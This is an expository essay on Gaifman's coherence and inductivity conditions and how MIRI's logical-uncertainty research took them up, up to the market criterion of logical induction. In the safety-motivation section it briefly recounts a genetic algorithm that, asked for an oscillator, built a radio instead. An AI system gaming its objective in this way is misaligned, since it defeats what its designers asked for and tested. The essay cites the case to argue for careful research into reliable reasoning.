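# Gaifman's coherence and inductivity conditions in MIRI's work on logical uncertainty

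## Probabilities for mathematical sentences and Gaifman's two conditions

Coherence and inductivity are two conditions on how a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. Coherence requires that every theorem have probability 1 and that, when two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true equal the sum of their probabilities. Inductivity applies to claims about all the natural numbers when a computation can check each case. As a reasoner checks more cases of a true claim, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. Both conditions go back to the logician Haim Gaifman, who took his doctorate under Alfred Tarski and worked on the foundations of probability as Rudolf Carnap's research assistant, according to his Columbia University profile page. *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) is the founding paper.

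Half a century later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, took up both conditions as tests of good reasoning about facts that nobody has yet proved. The theory they eventually built, presented in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), keeps coherence as a condition on the probabilities that reasoning converges to, but drops inductivity.

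### A known machine with an unknown output

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, describes a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes a ball and drops it into one of the outputs. A reasoner may be unsure where the ball will come out because it does not know which machine is in the box. It may also know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unsure, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from facts one already has, is logical uncertainty. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on the subject, uses software instead of a box. The reasoner knows a programming language and a program, but does not know what the program outputs.

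Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical sentences that can be proved or disproved, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this law to a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. If φ is true, then it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would naturally give φ a probability of 10%, but the law forbids this in both cases. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

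The law is hard to drop because it follows from the way probability theory represents events. Gaifman and Snir (1982) explain in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* that the usual framework treats an event as a set of possible worlds. No possible world contains this exact machine and a ball that leaves it by the wrong chute, so that outcome has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein consider allowing some logically impossible worlds, but this requires specifying which ones.

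### Peano Arithmetic and its models

Gaifman's approach assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. MIRI usually used the language of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. PA can express claims about computations, so one can write an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the ball in the boxed machine drops into the top chute. Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear how much of a realistic agent's reasoning this captures, and treat it as a starting point.

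A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model, and "true" without qualification means true in this model. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain a copy of the natural numbers plus larger elements that can't be reached by counting up from zero in finitely many steps.

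PA's axioms do not rule out such elements. We can add to PA a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these new axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finitely many of them if c is large enough. The new axioms are therefore consistent with PA, so some model of PA satisfies them all. Any sentence that PA proves holds in all its models. A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes holds in some models and fails in others, and Gödel showed that such sentences exist.

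Logicians sort sentences by their quantifiers, and two shapes matter here:

- A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computation can check each case ψ(x). An example is the theorem that every natural number is a sum of four squares: for any given number, a finite search settles the matter.
- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", again with a checkable ψ. "This program halts on every input" is one: for every input x there is a number of steps y after which the program has stopped.

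A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking values does not refute a Π2 sentence in the same way, because a search that has found no y for a given x may still find one later.

### Coherence

The definition in the form MIRI used comes from Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*. Let T be a theory such as PA, and let P give every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent with respect to T if

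1. P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ, and
2. P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, because the two exclude each other and T proves that one of them holds. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ excludes ¬ψ, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is at most 1. Since P(¬ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), this gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which is the troublesome law from earlier, with provability in T as the test of implication.

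Gaifman proved that every coherent assignment P is a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories that extend T, where a theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the result in terms of models: P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model of T drawn at random. Any way of drawing a model at random yields a coherent assignment, because theorems hold in every model and sentences that exclude each other never hold in the same model. It is harder to prove that every coherent assignment arises this way. The proof for PA by Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, relies on the fact that proofs are finite, which is also why nonstandard models are possible.

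So a coherent reasoner over PA is, in effect, unsure which model of PA is the real one. But a coherent P gives the ball's true exit from the box probability 1 from the start, because a complete record of the machine's run amounts to a proof of where the ball comes out. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a description of what a reasoner might know after thinking forever. What to require of a reasoner that has had only finite time to think is a separate problem.

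### From the cases to the whole

Carnap's earlier program of putting probabilities on sentences used a language without quantifiers, as Gaifman and Snir recall. Gaifman moved to full first-order logic, where "for every x" is part of the language, and so he had to say how the probability of a general claim relates to the probabilities of its cases. His answer, which Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later named Gaifman's condition, is that for every formula ψ

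P(∀x ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) as n → ∞.

Coherence alone guarantees that the limit exists and is at least P(∀x ψ(x)). Each longer conjunction implies the shorter ones, so the probabilities on the right never rise as n grows. The general claim implies every conjunction, so these probabilities never fall below P(∀x ψ(x)). Gaifman's condition adds that the limit equals P(∀x ψ(x)).

A gap would damage learning. If a reasoner gives probability 0.1 to the claim that every toss of a certain coin lands heads, then after a run of heads the claim's conditional probability is 0.1 divided by the probability of that run. If the probabilities of longer and longer runs fall toward 0.1, as the condition requires, the quotient rises toward 1 and enough heads will convince the reasoner. If they level off at 0.5 instead, the quotient never exceeds 0.2, however many heads come up. The reasoner is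 then reserving probability 0.4 for the odd possibility that toss 0, toss 1, toss 2 and so on all land heads while "every toss lands heads" is false.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, explain how the condition removes such possibilities: roughly, it confines probability to interpretations in which the language can name everything that makes a difference. (The claim must also start above zero, since no evidence raises a probability of 0.)

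Gaifman's condition is very strong in arithmetic, because only the standard model consists entirely of elements named by numerals. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent with respect to PA and meets Gaifman's condition for every formula, then P gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence true in the standard model and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on quantifier complexity. Each case of a Π1 sentence is checkable, and PA decides it correctly. If the sentence is true, every finite conjunction of its cases therefore has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the sentence. If it is false, PA refutes one of its cases, so the sentence has probability 0. The cases of a Π2 sentence are negations of Π1 sentences, whose probabilities have already been shown to match their truth values, so the same argument applies to Π2 sentences and then to each higher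 level.

This was not a problem for Gaifman and Snir, because their framework holds arithmetic fixed in all possible worlds. Its truths have probability 1 by definition, and the uncertainty concerns additional "empirical" predicates, such as the results of coin tosses. But the full condition rules out any uncertainty about arithmetic itself, so it doesn't suit someone who has that kind of uncertainty.

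The requirement on MIRI's list, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "Gaifman Inductivity", was weaker than Gaifman's own condition, though the shared name makes the two easy to confuse. It covers only Π1 sentences. As the examples a reasoner has seen approach all examples, its belief in the sentence should approach certainty. If P is coherent over PA, the true cases already have probability 1, so inductivity requires every true Π1 sentence to have probability 1. It doesn't directly constrain Π2 sentences. Some true Π2 sentences can't be proved from PA together with all the true Π1 sentences, and a P that is both coherent and inductive may give one of those probability 0.7, whereas Gaifman's condition would require 1.

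### An example: the consistency of PA

Con(PA) is the sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so each one has a code number, and checking a given x means decoding it and seeing whether the result is a PA proof that ends in, say, 0 = 1. Con(PA) is therefore a Π1 sentence. It is true, and ordinary set theory proves it. PA proves each case separately (0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not, and so on), but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA).

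So PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent and has models. In such a model, some element satisfies "codes a proof of a contradiction". That element cannot be 0, 1, or any other number with a numeral, because PA proves of each of these numbers that it does not code such a proof. The element is therefore nonstandard, and the "proof" it codes is not a finite text that anyone could write down.

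Suppose we mix two complete theories with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first contains every sentence true in the standard model, and the second contains every sentence true in some model with a nonstandard counterexample to Con(PA). By Gaifman's theorem, the mixture is coherent. Each case of Con(PA) holds in both theories, so it has probability 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, as does the conjunction of the first million cases. But Con(PA) itself holds only in the first theory, so it has probability 0.6.

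This is the same gap as in the coin example, but here checking cases does not help at all. A coherent P already assigns probability 1 to every case, so the conditional probability of Con(PA) after a million successful checks is 0.6 divided by 1, which is still 0.6. Coherence would also allow 0.01. For this sentence, inductivity and Gaifman's condition both require 1.

As Yuan notes, a reasoner who comes to believe that PA is consistent can remove the 0.4 by conditioning on that belief, which rules out the models where PA is inconsistent. But this adds Con(PA) as a new axiom, and the resulting theory cannot prove its own consistency either. Conditioning therefore has to be repeated for each new theory, whereas inductivity requires probability 1 for all these consistency sentences at once.

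Whether 0.6 is a mistake depends on what the probabilities are meant to describe. If "number" means an ordinary number, a reasoner has no reason to reserve 0.4 for a counterexample that is not one. But someone who wants certainty only for sentences provable in PA will consider a probability of 1 too high.

### Estimates that settle without saying when

No algorithm computes a coherent assignment over PA exactly. A weaker requirement is that P be computably approximable. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant et al.) defines this using an algorithm that takes a stage n and a sentence φ and returns a rational number Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. The algorithm approximates P if, for each φ, Mₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) as n grows.

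Estimates can converge without any sign that they have done so. Consider an algorithm for Π1 sentences that checks cases 0 to n at stage n and returns 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. For every Π1 sentence, its answers settle on the truth after changing at most once. Yet if the first counterexample is the number 10¹⁰⁰, the algorithm returns 1 at every earlier stage, just as it would for a true sentence. An answer of 0 is final in this case, but in general even that assurance is missing. As Mercier and colleagues stress, nothing guarantees at any finite stage that the current estimate is close to the limit, or shows whether it is too high or too low.

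The same algorithm shows that certainty about true Π1 sentences is easy to approximate on its own. It is harder for one algorithm to also give coherent probabilities to all the other sentences, and *Logical Induction* reports that no method can be computably approximable, coherent in the limit and inductive at once.

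## Why MIRI wanted reasoners with these properties

MIRI's researchers cared about probabilities for arithmetical sentences because they expected that advanced AI systems would constantly have to predict computations they had not carried out. An agent does this when it weighs a plan, considers running a piece of software or works out what an observation implies. Soares and Fallenstein think that almost all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human agent must be of this kind. Soares (2016) goes further in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* and treats the whole AI problem as a problem of logical uncertainty. Let f be the function that takes an agent's next action and returns how good the universe is if the agent takes it. The agent needs to find an action for which f is large, but it cannot simply evaluate f for every action.

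MIRI worried most about self-modification. An agent that rewrites itself may know its successor's code exactly, but it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by changing itself, the outcome depends entirely on how well the original system reasoned about the changes.

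MIRI's researchers did not think testing would be enough to justify trust in such reasoning. In one of their examples, a genetic algorithm meant to make an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more capable system could find strategies that no tester had imagined. So they wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and later an explanation of why the system solves it. Their model for this is chess, where no computer can build the full tree of possible games, but it is hard to say why a heuristic should work without the idea of that tree.

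Logical uncertainty had no counterpart to the game tree. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. In such cases, researchers commonly list properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, then look for connections and conflicts among them. MIRI's lists changed a good deal between 2013 and 2016.

### A mathematician with finite memory

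Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, explains why an AI would need a logical prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to sentences before taking further proofs or axioms into account. The AI will prove or refute many mathematical statements but remain unsure about many others. For example, it may not know whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Each time it finds a pair larger than any it has seen, it should become very slightly more confident that there are. This is the intuition behind inductivity, although the condition MIRI later listed doesn't cover the twin prime conjecture, because the conjecture is a Π2 sentence (for every x there is a twin pair above x).

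Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, wrote up the workshop's discussion of priors. Hahn imagines a mathematician with finite memory who keeps only a set S of sentences in mind. The mathematician's beliefs must be coherent, but only as far as S reaches. For example, two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses nothing outside S. Such a mathematician can be certain of PA's axioms and their simple consequences while doubting a theorem whose proof needs other sentences. The participants then settled, "very roughly", on four further properties for the prior:

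1. It is a computable function of S, and there is a quick way to approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit, whatever the order in which sentences join S.
3. A sentence of length ℓ gets probability at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces it to 0.
4. Given that 90% of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true, any particular φ(c) gets probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

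The third property prevents the reasoner from assigning near-zero probability to a statement that may turn out to be true. Most of the discussion was about the fourth property, because Abram Demski's prior, the best then available, seemed to violate it.

Demski's prior builds a random theory. The process draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and accepts each as true unless it contradicts the sentences already accepted or follows from them. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process makes it true. Suppose no axiom constrains a predicate φ, and we condition on the statement that exactly 90% of φ(1), …, φ(10¹⁰⁰) are true. By Hahn's account, the process in effect flips a fair coin for roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ instances it reaches. By then it has made 10⁹⁹ of them false, which is all that the statement allows, so it must make the rest true. The overall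 frequency is 90%, as required, but the process tends to reach instances with short descriptions first, so they get a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.9.

In the discussion under Fallenstein's post, Demski objected that the 90% statement would favor simple theories that fit it, such as the theory that φ holds for every number not divisible by 10. Someone then asked about a sequence that is 90% true but follows no simple rule, and the person who answered conceded that the prior might still put the simpler instances closer to 50%.

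Inductivity is not among the four properties. Hahn said in the same discussion that most existing proposals, including Demski's, could already learn universal rules such as "P(x) is true for all odd x". The workshop focused on what Hahn called "specialization", which means going from a statistical claim to a single instance.

### Impossible possibilities and logical priors

In the 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein split logical uncertainty into two open problems. The first, which they call "Impossible Possibilities," is how a reasoner with limited deductive power can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. They point out that an agent that is certain of short contradictions is hardly treating sentences as logic, so its probabilities must preserve some logical structure. Preserving every implication, however, would take unlimited deductive power. They describe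 coherence as the standard answer in the literature and credit it to Gaifman's 1964 paper and to later work by Paul Christiano. They suggest that a limited reasoner could consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it as soon as a contradiction appears. In the box example, the reasoner treats both exits as possible until it has traced enough of the mechanism to exclude one.

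Without some structure of this kind, a belief about one sentence would have no bearing on any other. Soares later illustrated this with a probability distribution in which the variables named "φ" and "not φ" are completely uncorrelated. Such a distribution can be defined, but it will not help anyone reason about φ, because the names are only labels.

The second problem, "Logical Priors," is to determine which priors are satisfactory and whether a bounded reasoner can approximate them. A great many priors are coherent. Soares and Fallenstein want one that gives nonzero probability to the set of complete theories extending PA, so that a reasoner can come to accept PA and still be uncertain about what PA leaves open. This is difficult because PA has infinitely many axioms, including a separate induction axiom for each formula. Suppose a prior treats the induction axioms as independent and gives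 each probability 1/2. Then the first k hold together with probability 2^−k, and all of them hold with probability 0. A reasoner can't condition on an event of probability 0 in the ordinary way, so this one can never adopt PA. Soares reports that Demski's prior has this defect. So does the most direct application of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of sequence prediction that favors simple hypotheses.

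Soares and Fallenstein don't name inductivity in the agenda. They call the prior of Hutter and colleagues desirable but note that it has no computable approximation, and they find the proposals of Demski and Christiano not fully satisfactory. They also write that it is "not yet clear which properties are desirable in a logical prior", or which are possible. So in 2014 coherence was the accepted starting point, but what else to require was still an open question.

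Soares and Fallenstein followed the agenda in January 2015 with *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, the third of six reports on MIRI's research program. They review historical results and open problems, and argue that highly reliable artificial reasoners will require a better theory than any that exists.

When MIRI invited online discussion of the report, one reader objected to its proposed tests for priors. The reader argued that a prior can have a property that its computable approximations lack, and that an agent's probabilities change as it uses computing power on deductions. The reader therefore saw little use in testing a computed prior in the limit of large resources, and wanted to test the limit of the entire algorithm that assigns the probabilities. Soares agreed about the algorithm but defended the properties as a "litmus test". He argued that researchers would have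 to develop the prior and the approximation algorithm together, and that the tests would show early whether an idea was worth pursuing.

That seems right for ruling methods out. If a method's limit is incoherent, one can drop the method without studying its behavior at finite times. Passing the test is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. The case-checking algorithm from the previous section has a perfect limit on Π1 sentences, but its answers can be wrong for a very long time.

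The same reader thought the report's treatment of "true arithmetic" was unusually realist, as if one model of PA were the real one. Soares was not particularly committed to that view, but he found the problem more interesting for a reasoner who has one specific model in mind and can't compute which one. Inductivity makes most sense for roughly this kind of reasoner, one who is reasoning about the standard model and not just about what PA proves.

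### Seventeen desiderata

By 2016 MIRI had a theory of its own to present. Garrabrant and colleagues begin by collecting 17 desiderata from several decades of literature. In shortened form, they ask for the following:

1. **Computable approximability:** an algorithm assigns the probabilities and refines them over time.
2. **Coherence in the limit:** the beliefs that the reasoner would have after thinking forever are coherent.
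3. **Approximate coherence:** at finite times, the reasoner already respects logical relations that it knows about, such as the fact that two claims exclude each other.
4. **Learning of statistical patterns:** without better information, the reasoner gives a claim the frequency with which similar claims are true.
5. **Calibration:** of the claims it considers 30% likely, about 30% are true.
6. **Non-dogmatism:** it is never certain about a mathematical claim without a basis in proof.
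7. **Uniform non-dogmatism:** it gives nonzero probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many.
8. **Universal inductivity:** with enough time, it does at least as well as the universal semimeasure, the uncomputable ideal predictor from Solomonoff's theory.
9. **Approximate Bayesianism:** it has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem.
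10. **Introspection:** if it knows something, it knows that it knows it.
11. **Self-trust:** it expects its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones.
12. **Approximate inexploitability:** nobody can in practice run a Dutch book against it, that is, sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.
13. **Gaifman inductivity:** as it sees more and more cases of a Π1 sentence, approaching all of them, its belief in the sentence approaches certainty.
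14. **Efficiency:** the algorithm runs fast enough for practical use.
15. **Decision rationality:** it directs its computing power at the claims that matter for a decision.
16. **Answers to counterpossible questions:** it can say something sensible about what would follow if, for instance, Fermat's last theorem were false.
17. **Use of old evidence:** when it thinks of a new theory, facts it already knew can count in the theory's favor.

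Coherence now appears twice, once for the limit and once for finite times. The classical argument for it is the Dutch book. A reasoner who gives probability 0.6 to a sentence and also to its negation will pay $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out $1. But full safety from Dutch books is too strict a standard for a limited reasoner. A bookie who has proved a sentence can win money from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Item 12 therefore requires only safety in practice.

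Inductivity was not in the agenda but is now item 13. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute it to Gaifman, mention that Hutter and colleagues advocated it, and say it is appealing because a reasoner that has it generalizes well.

Someone concerned with safety would want this because some safety claims are Π1 sentences. "This program never deletes that file" is one, because a computation can check, for each number of steps, whether the file is still there. Fallenstein had noted in 2013, while discussing agents that must approve their own successors, that Π1 sentences can express goals such as "The world is not destroyed before time n", if the world is computable. Coherence gives such a claim probability 1 in the limit if PA proves it. Inductivity is meant for true claims that PA can't prove, where a coherent reasoner may confirm every step and still give the claim probability 0.6, as in the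 example of Con(PA).

Garrabrant and colleagues don't treat the list as a specification. They doubt whether introspection is desirable, and some of the items conflict. For a reasoner whose proofs are PA proofs, item 6 forbids certainty about Con(PA), while items 2 and 13 together require it. Their algorithm meets items 1 to 12 and fails 13, 14 and 15, and they say it is unclear whether it meets the last two items on the list.

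They designed the algorithm to meet only items 1 and 12, and then proved that items 2 to 11 follow. This is better support than the list provides by itself. Any one intuition about good reasoning may be mistaken, but it would be odd for ten of them to follow from a single condition unrelated to good reasoning. They add that people could disagree about how well the algorithm meets some items, since several of the guarantees hold only asymptotically.

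### Doubts about logic, and about the properties

While considering a grant to MIRI in 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own technical advisers, to assess recent MIRI papers, including *Inductive Coherence*. The reviews, collected in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), were mostly unenthusiastic about the work's relevance to safety. One adviser, writing about a MIRI paper on self-reference in a theorem prover, expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that used logic when it helped but did not fundamentally reason by proving theorems, so obstacles in formal logic might never affect them. Another thought that people would probably train systems to reason well and that their reliability would be an empirical question.

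Soares agreed that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. He replied that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". MIRI thought that assigning probabilities to logical sentences was the simplest formal setting for studying reasoning with limited deduction. Soares also argued that heuristics approximate something, and if the thing they approximate wouldn't work, the heuristics probably won't work well either. This is a fair defense of logic as a model, but it leaves open which properties of the model matter in a real system.

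Some reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* questioned its choice of properties. An outside reviewer saw no clear reason to think they were the "right" ones, and asked in what sense the limit of the estimates for a sentence independent of PA is a useful probability. Inductivity would give an answer for true Π1 sentences, since it would require their probability to be 1, but it would also mean giving up computability.

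One of the advisers thought probabilities for logical propositions were a nice simplified setting but doubted that the paper's guarantees had much to do with safety. A system can miss some pattern and still be safe if it is well calibrated. A system that meets the paper's condition might also be dangerous with finite computing power, because the condition lets it be certain of something unproved as long as more computation would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research on whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, such as work that had corrected systematic overoptimism in a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

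Soares thought such research was worthwhile but that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. He also conceded that *Inductive Coherence* was not particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple methods for respecting logical relations did not fit together with the simple methods for learning statistical patterns, and attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

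Neither side expected people to have, by default, a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought the main disagreement was that he was more pessimistic about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The success of trained neural networks since then counts against that hope, but it doesn't show whether alignment is feasible without such an understanding.

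MIRI has since given up this line of research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) made public communication and policy its top priority, citing growing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment in time. It also announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that June and continue as independent researchers.

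## Coherence: what can be asked of a reasoner with limited time

No algorithm can be fully coherent, so MIRI's list has separate items for coherence in the limit and approximate coherence at finite times. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so a reasoner that is coherent over PA is certain of that output even when the program would take longer to run than the universe has existed.

To see that no algorithm can compute a coherent P, suppose one did. Then the test "is P(φ) above 1/2?" would always return an answer, yes for every theorem of PA and no for every sentence that PA refutes. Let g be a program that applies this test to the sentence "g outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) If the answer is yes, PA proves that g outputs 1 and so refutes "g outputs 0". If the answer is no, PA proves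 "g outputs 0". Either way, the test is wrong about a sentence that PA settles. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences "recursively inseparable", meaning that no algorithm that always halts can sort one from the other.

### Fewer sentences or more time

One option is to require coherence only among the sentences that a reasoner is considering, as Gaifman did in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. Demski explains in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that Gaifman's reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and its beliefs have to be coherent only with respect to deductions that stay inside that set. Gaifman's example is Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. It isn't, as a 1903 proof showed, so this belief and his other beliefs about multiplication together implied that 0 = 1. His beliefs are contradictory under full coherence,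 but they need not be under Gaifman's version if the set leaves out the long multiplication that reveals the factors. Hahn's mathematician with finite memory, from MIRI's 2013 workshop, is the same kind of reasoner.

This excuses Mersenne but gives him little guidance. If every deduction connecting two sentences passes outside the set, the rule does not restrict how their probabilities relate. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about proposals that suspend the laws of probability until someone proves the relevant implication. Such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

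Demski kept the whole language and aimed for an algorithm whose estimates need only converge to a coherent assignment over time. That assignment is the prior discussed at the workshop, in which the probability of φ is the chance that a random theory, built by adding one sentence at a time while staying consistent, eventually includes φ.

The construction guarantees coherence. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so the process eventually accepts it, and its probability is 1. For any other φ, the process eventually accepts either φ or ¬φ, because at least one of them is always consistent with what it has accepted and has some chance of being drawn at every step. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the finished theory contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains one of the two, and it never contains both, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. Demski's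 process starts with no accepted sentences. If it starts with PA's axioms instead, the result is coherent over PA.

Nobody can run this process, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. After each draw, Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time t and withdraws the newest sentence if it finds one. Once the sample theory contains φ or ¬φ, it records which and begins a new sample with a larger t. Some early samples contain contradictions that the search missed. But every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of samples containing φ converges to the right value.

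Demski also expected the estimates to behave sensibly before they reach the limit. If a general claim has a proof too long to find in the time available, its probability should tend to rise as more of its cases turn out true. Demski could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation, and coherence in the limit does not guarantee it.

### What coherence in the limit permits

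Let f be a slow program. The claims "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" exclude each other, yet an algorithm can give both of them probability 1 until it has finished running f on 7, then correct itself, and still converge to a coherent assignment. It can do the same with every other program. Its probabilities are then useless for the purpose MIRI had in mind. *Inductive Coherence* gives the example of someone who wants to know whether one program will outperform another on a particular dataset without taking the time to run both.

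Requiring the algorithm to be certain at stage n of every theorem with a proof of length n or less does not help, because finding the proof of a claim about f(7) may amount to running f.

*Inductive Coherence* puts the requirement on whole sequences of sentences instead. A sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is quickly computable if some program prints its nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. Only writing the sentences down has to be quick, and proving them may take vastly longer. With Mₙ(φ) again standing for the algorithm's estimate for φ at stage n, the algorithm is inductively coherent with respect to a theory T if

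1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction;
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that φₙ implies φₙ₊₁;
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

Stage n is judged on the nth sentence. Suppose that f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. Let φₙ be "f(n) = 0", let ψₙ be "f(n) = 1", and let χₙ be "neither". Exactly one of these is true for each n, so the algorithm's three estimates at stage n must sum to nearly 1 once n is large. It therefore can't be confident of both "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" at that stage, even if running f(n) would take until stage 2ⁿ. It may still be wrong about f(7), because the conditions concern limits and allow any finite number of mistakes.

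The rule about triples makes an inductively coherent algorithm come to assign high probability to theorems as fast as a program can list them, however long their proofs are. If every φₙ is a theorem, then φₙ and two copies of ⊥ form a valid triple, so Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. Constant sequences also count as quickly computable, and for these the conditions reduce to ordinary coherence in the limit. The convergence rule for sequences in which each sentence implies the next is needed for infinite families of mutually exclusive claims, such as "the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is the nth even number". If φₙ is the nth claim in such a family, the conditions together make Mₙ(φₙ) tend to 0.

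Garrabrant and colleagues met the definition by changing what Demski's process draws. Their version draws random programs, each of which prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and it accepts or rejects each list as a whole. A program k bits long that quickly prints only theorems has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ of being chosen on each draw. The approximation makes about 2ⁿ draws at stage n, so for large n it almost certainly draws this program. The nth theorem is then accepted with the rest of the list, long before anyone could prove it. The change also makes it possible to accept PA, which Demski's original prior could never do, since a single program can print all of PA's infinitely many axioms. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, calls this the key advance over the original. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, because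 it also checks proofs of length up to 2ⁿ at stage n.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that inductive coherence does not ensure a probability of about 10% for the claim that a given uncomputed digit of π is a 7. For the nth digit, the conditions force the ten probabilities to sum to nearly 1, but give no reason to expect them to be roughly equal. More generally, suppose a series of computations returns 1 a tenth of the time, and no polynomial-time method predicts the results better than a constant guess of 1/10. A good reasoner should then guess 1/10, but an inductively coherent one may not. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had found a way to recognize such random-looking sequences and learn their frequencies in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), but nobody yet knew how to combine the two approaches.

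### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* covers both kinds of pattern with one criterion, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Garrabrant (2017) also presented the criterion in a conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

1. Theorems arrive over time. By day n the reasoner has, for example, every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
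2. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the posted price.
3. A trader looks at the prices up to and including today's and places orders. Only traders who can work out their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n count.
4. To value a trader's cash and shares on day n, consider every way of assigning true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems so far. Each of these worlds gives the holdings a value.
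5. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds still open on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

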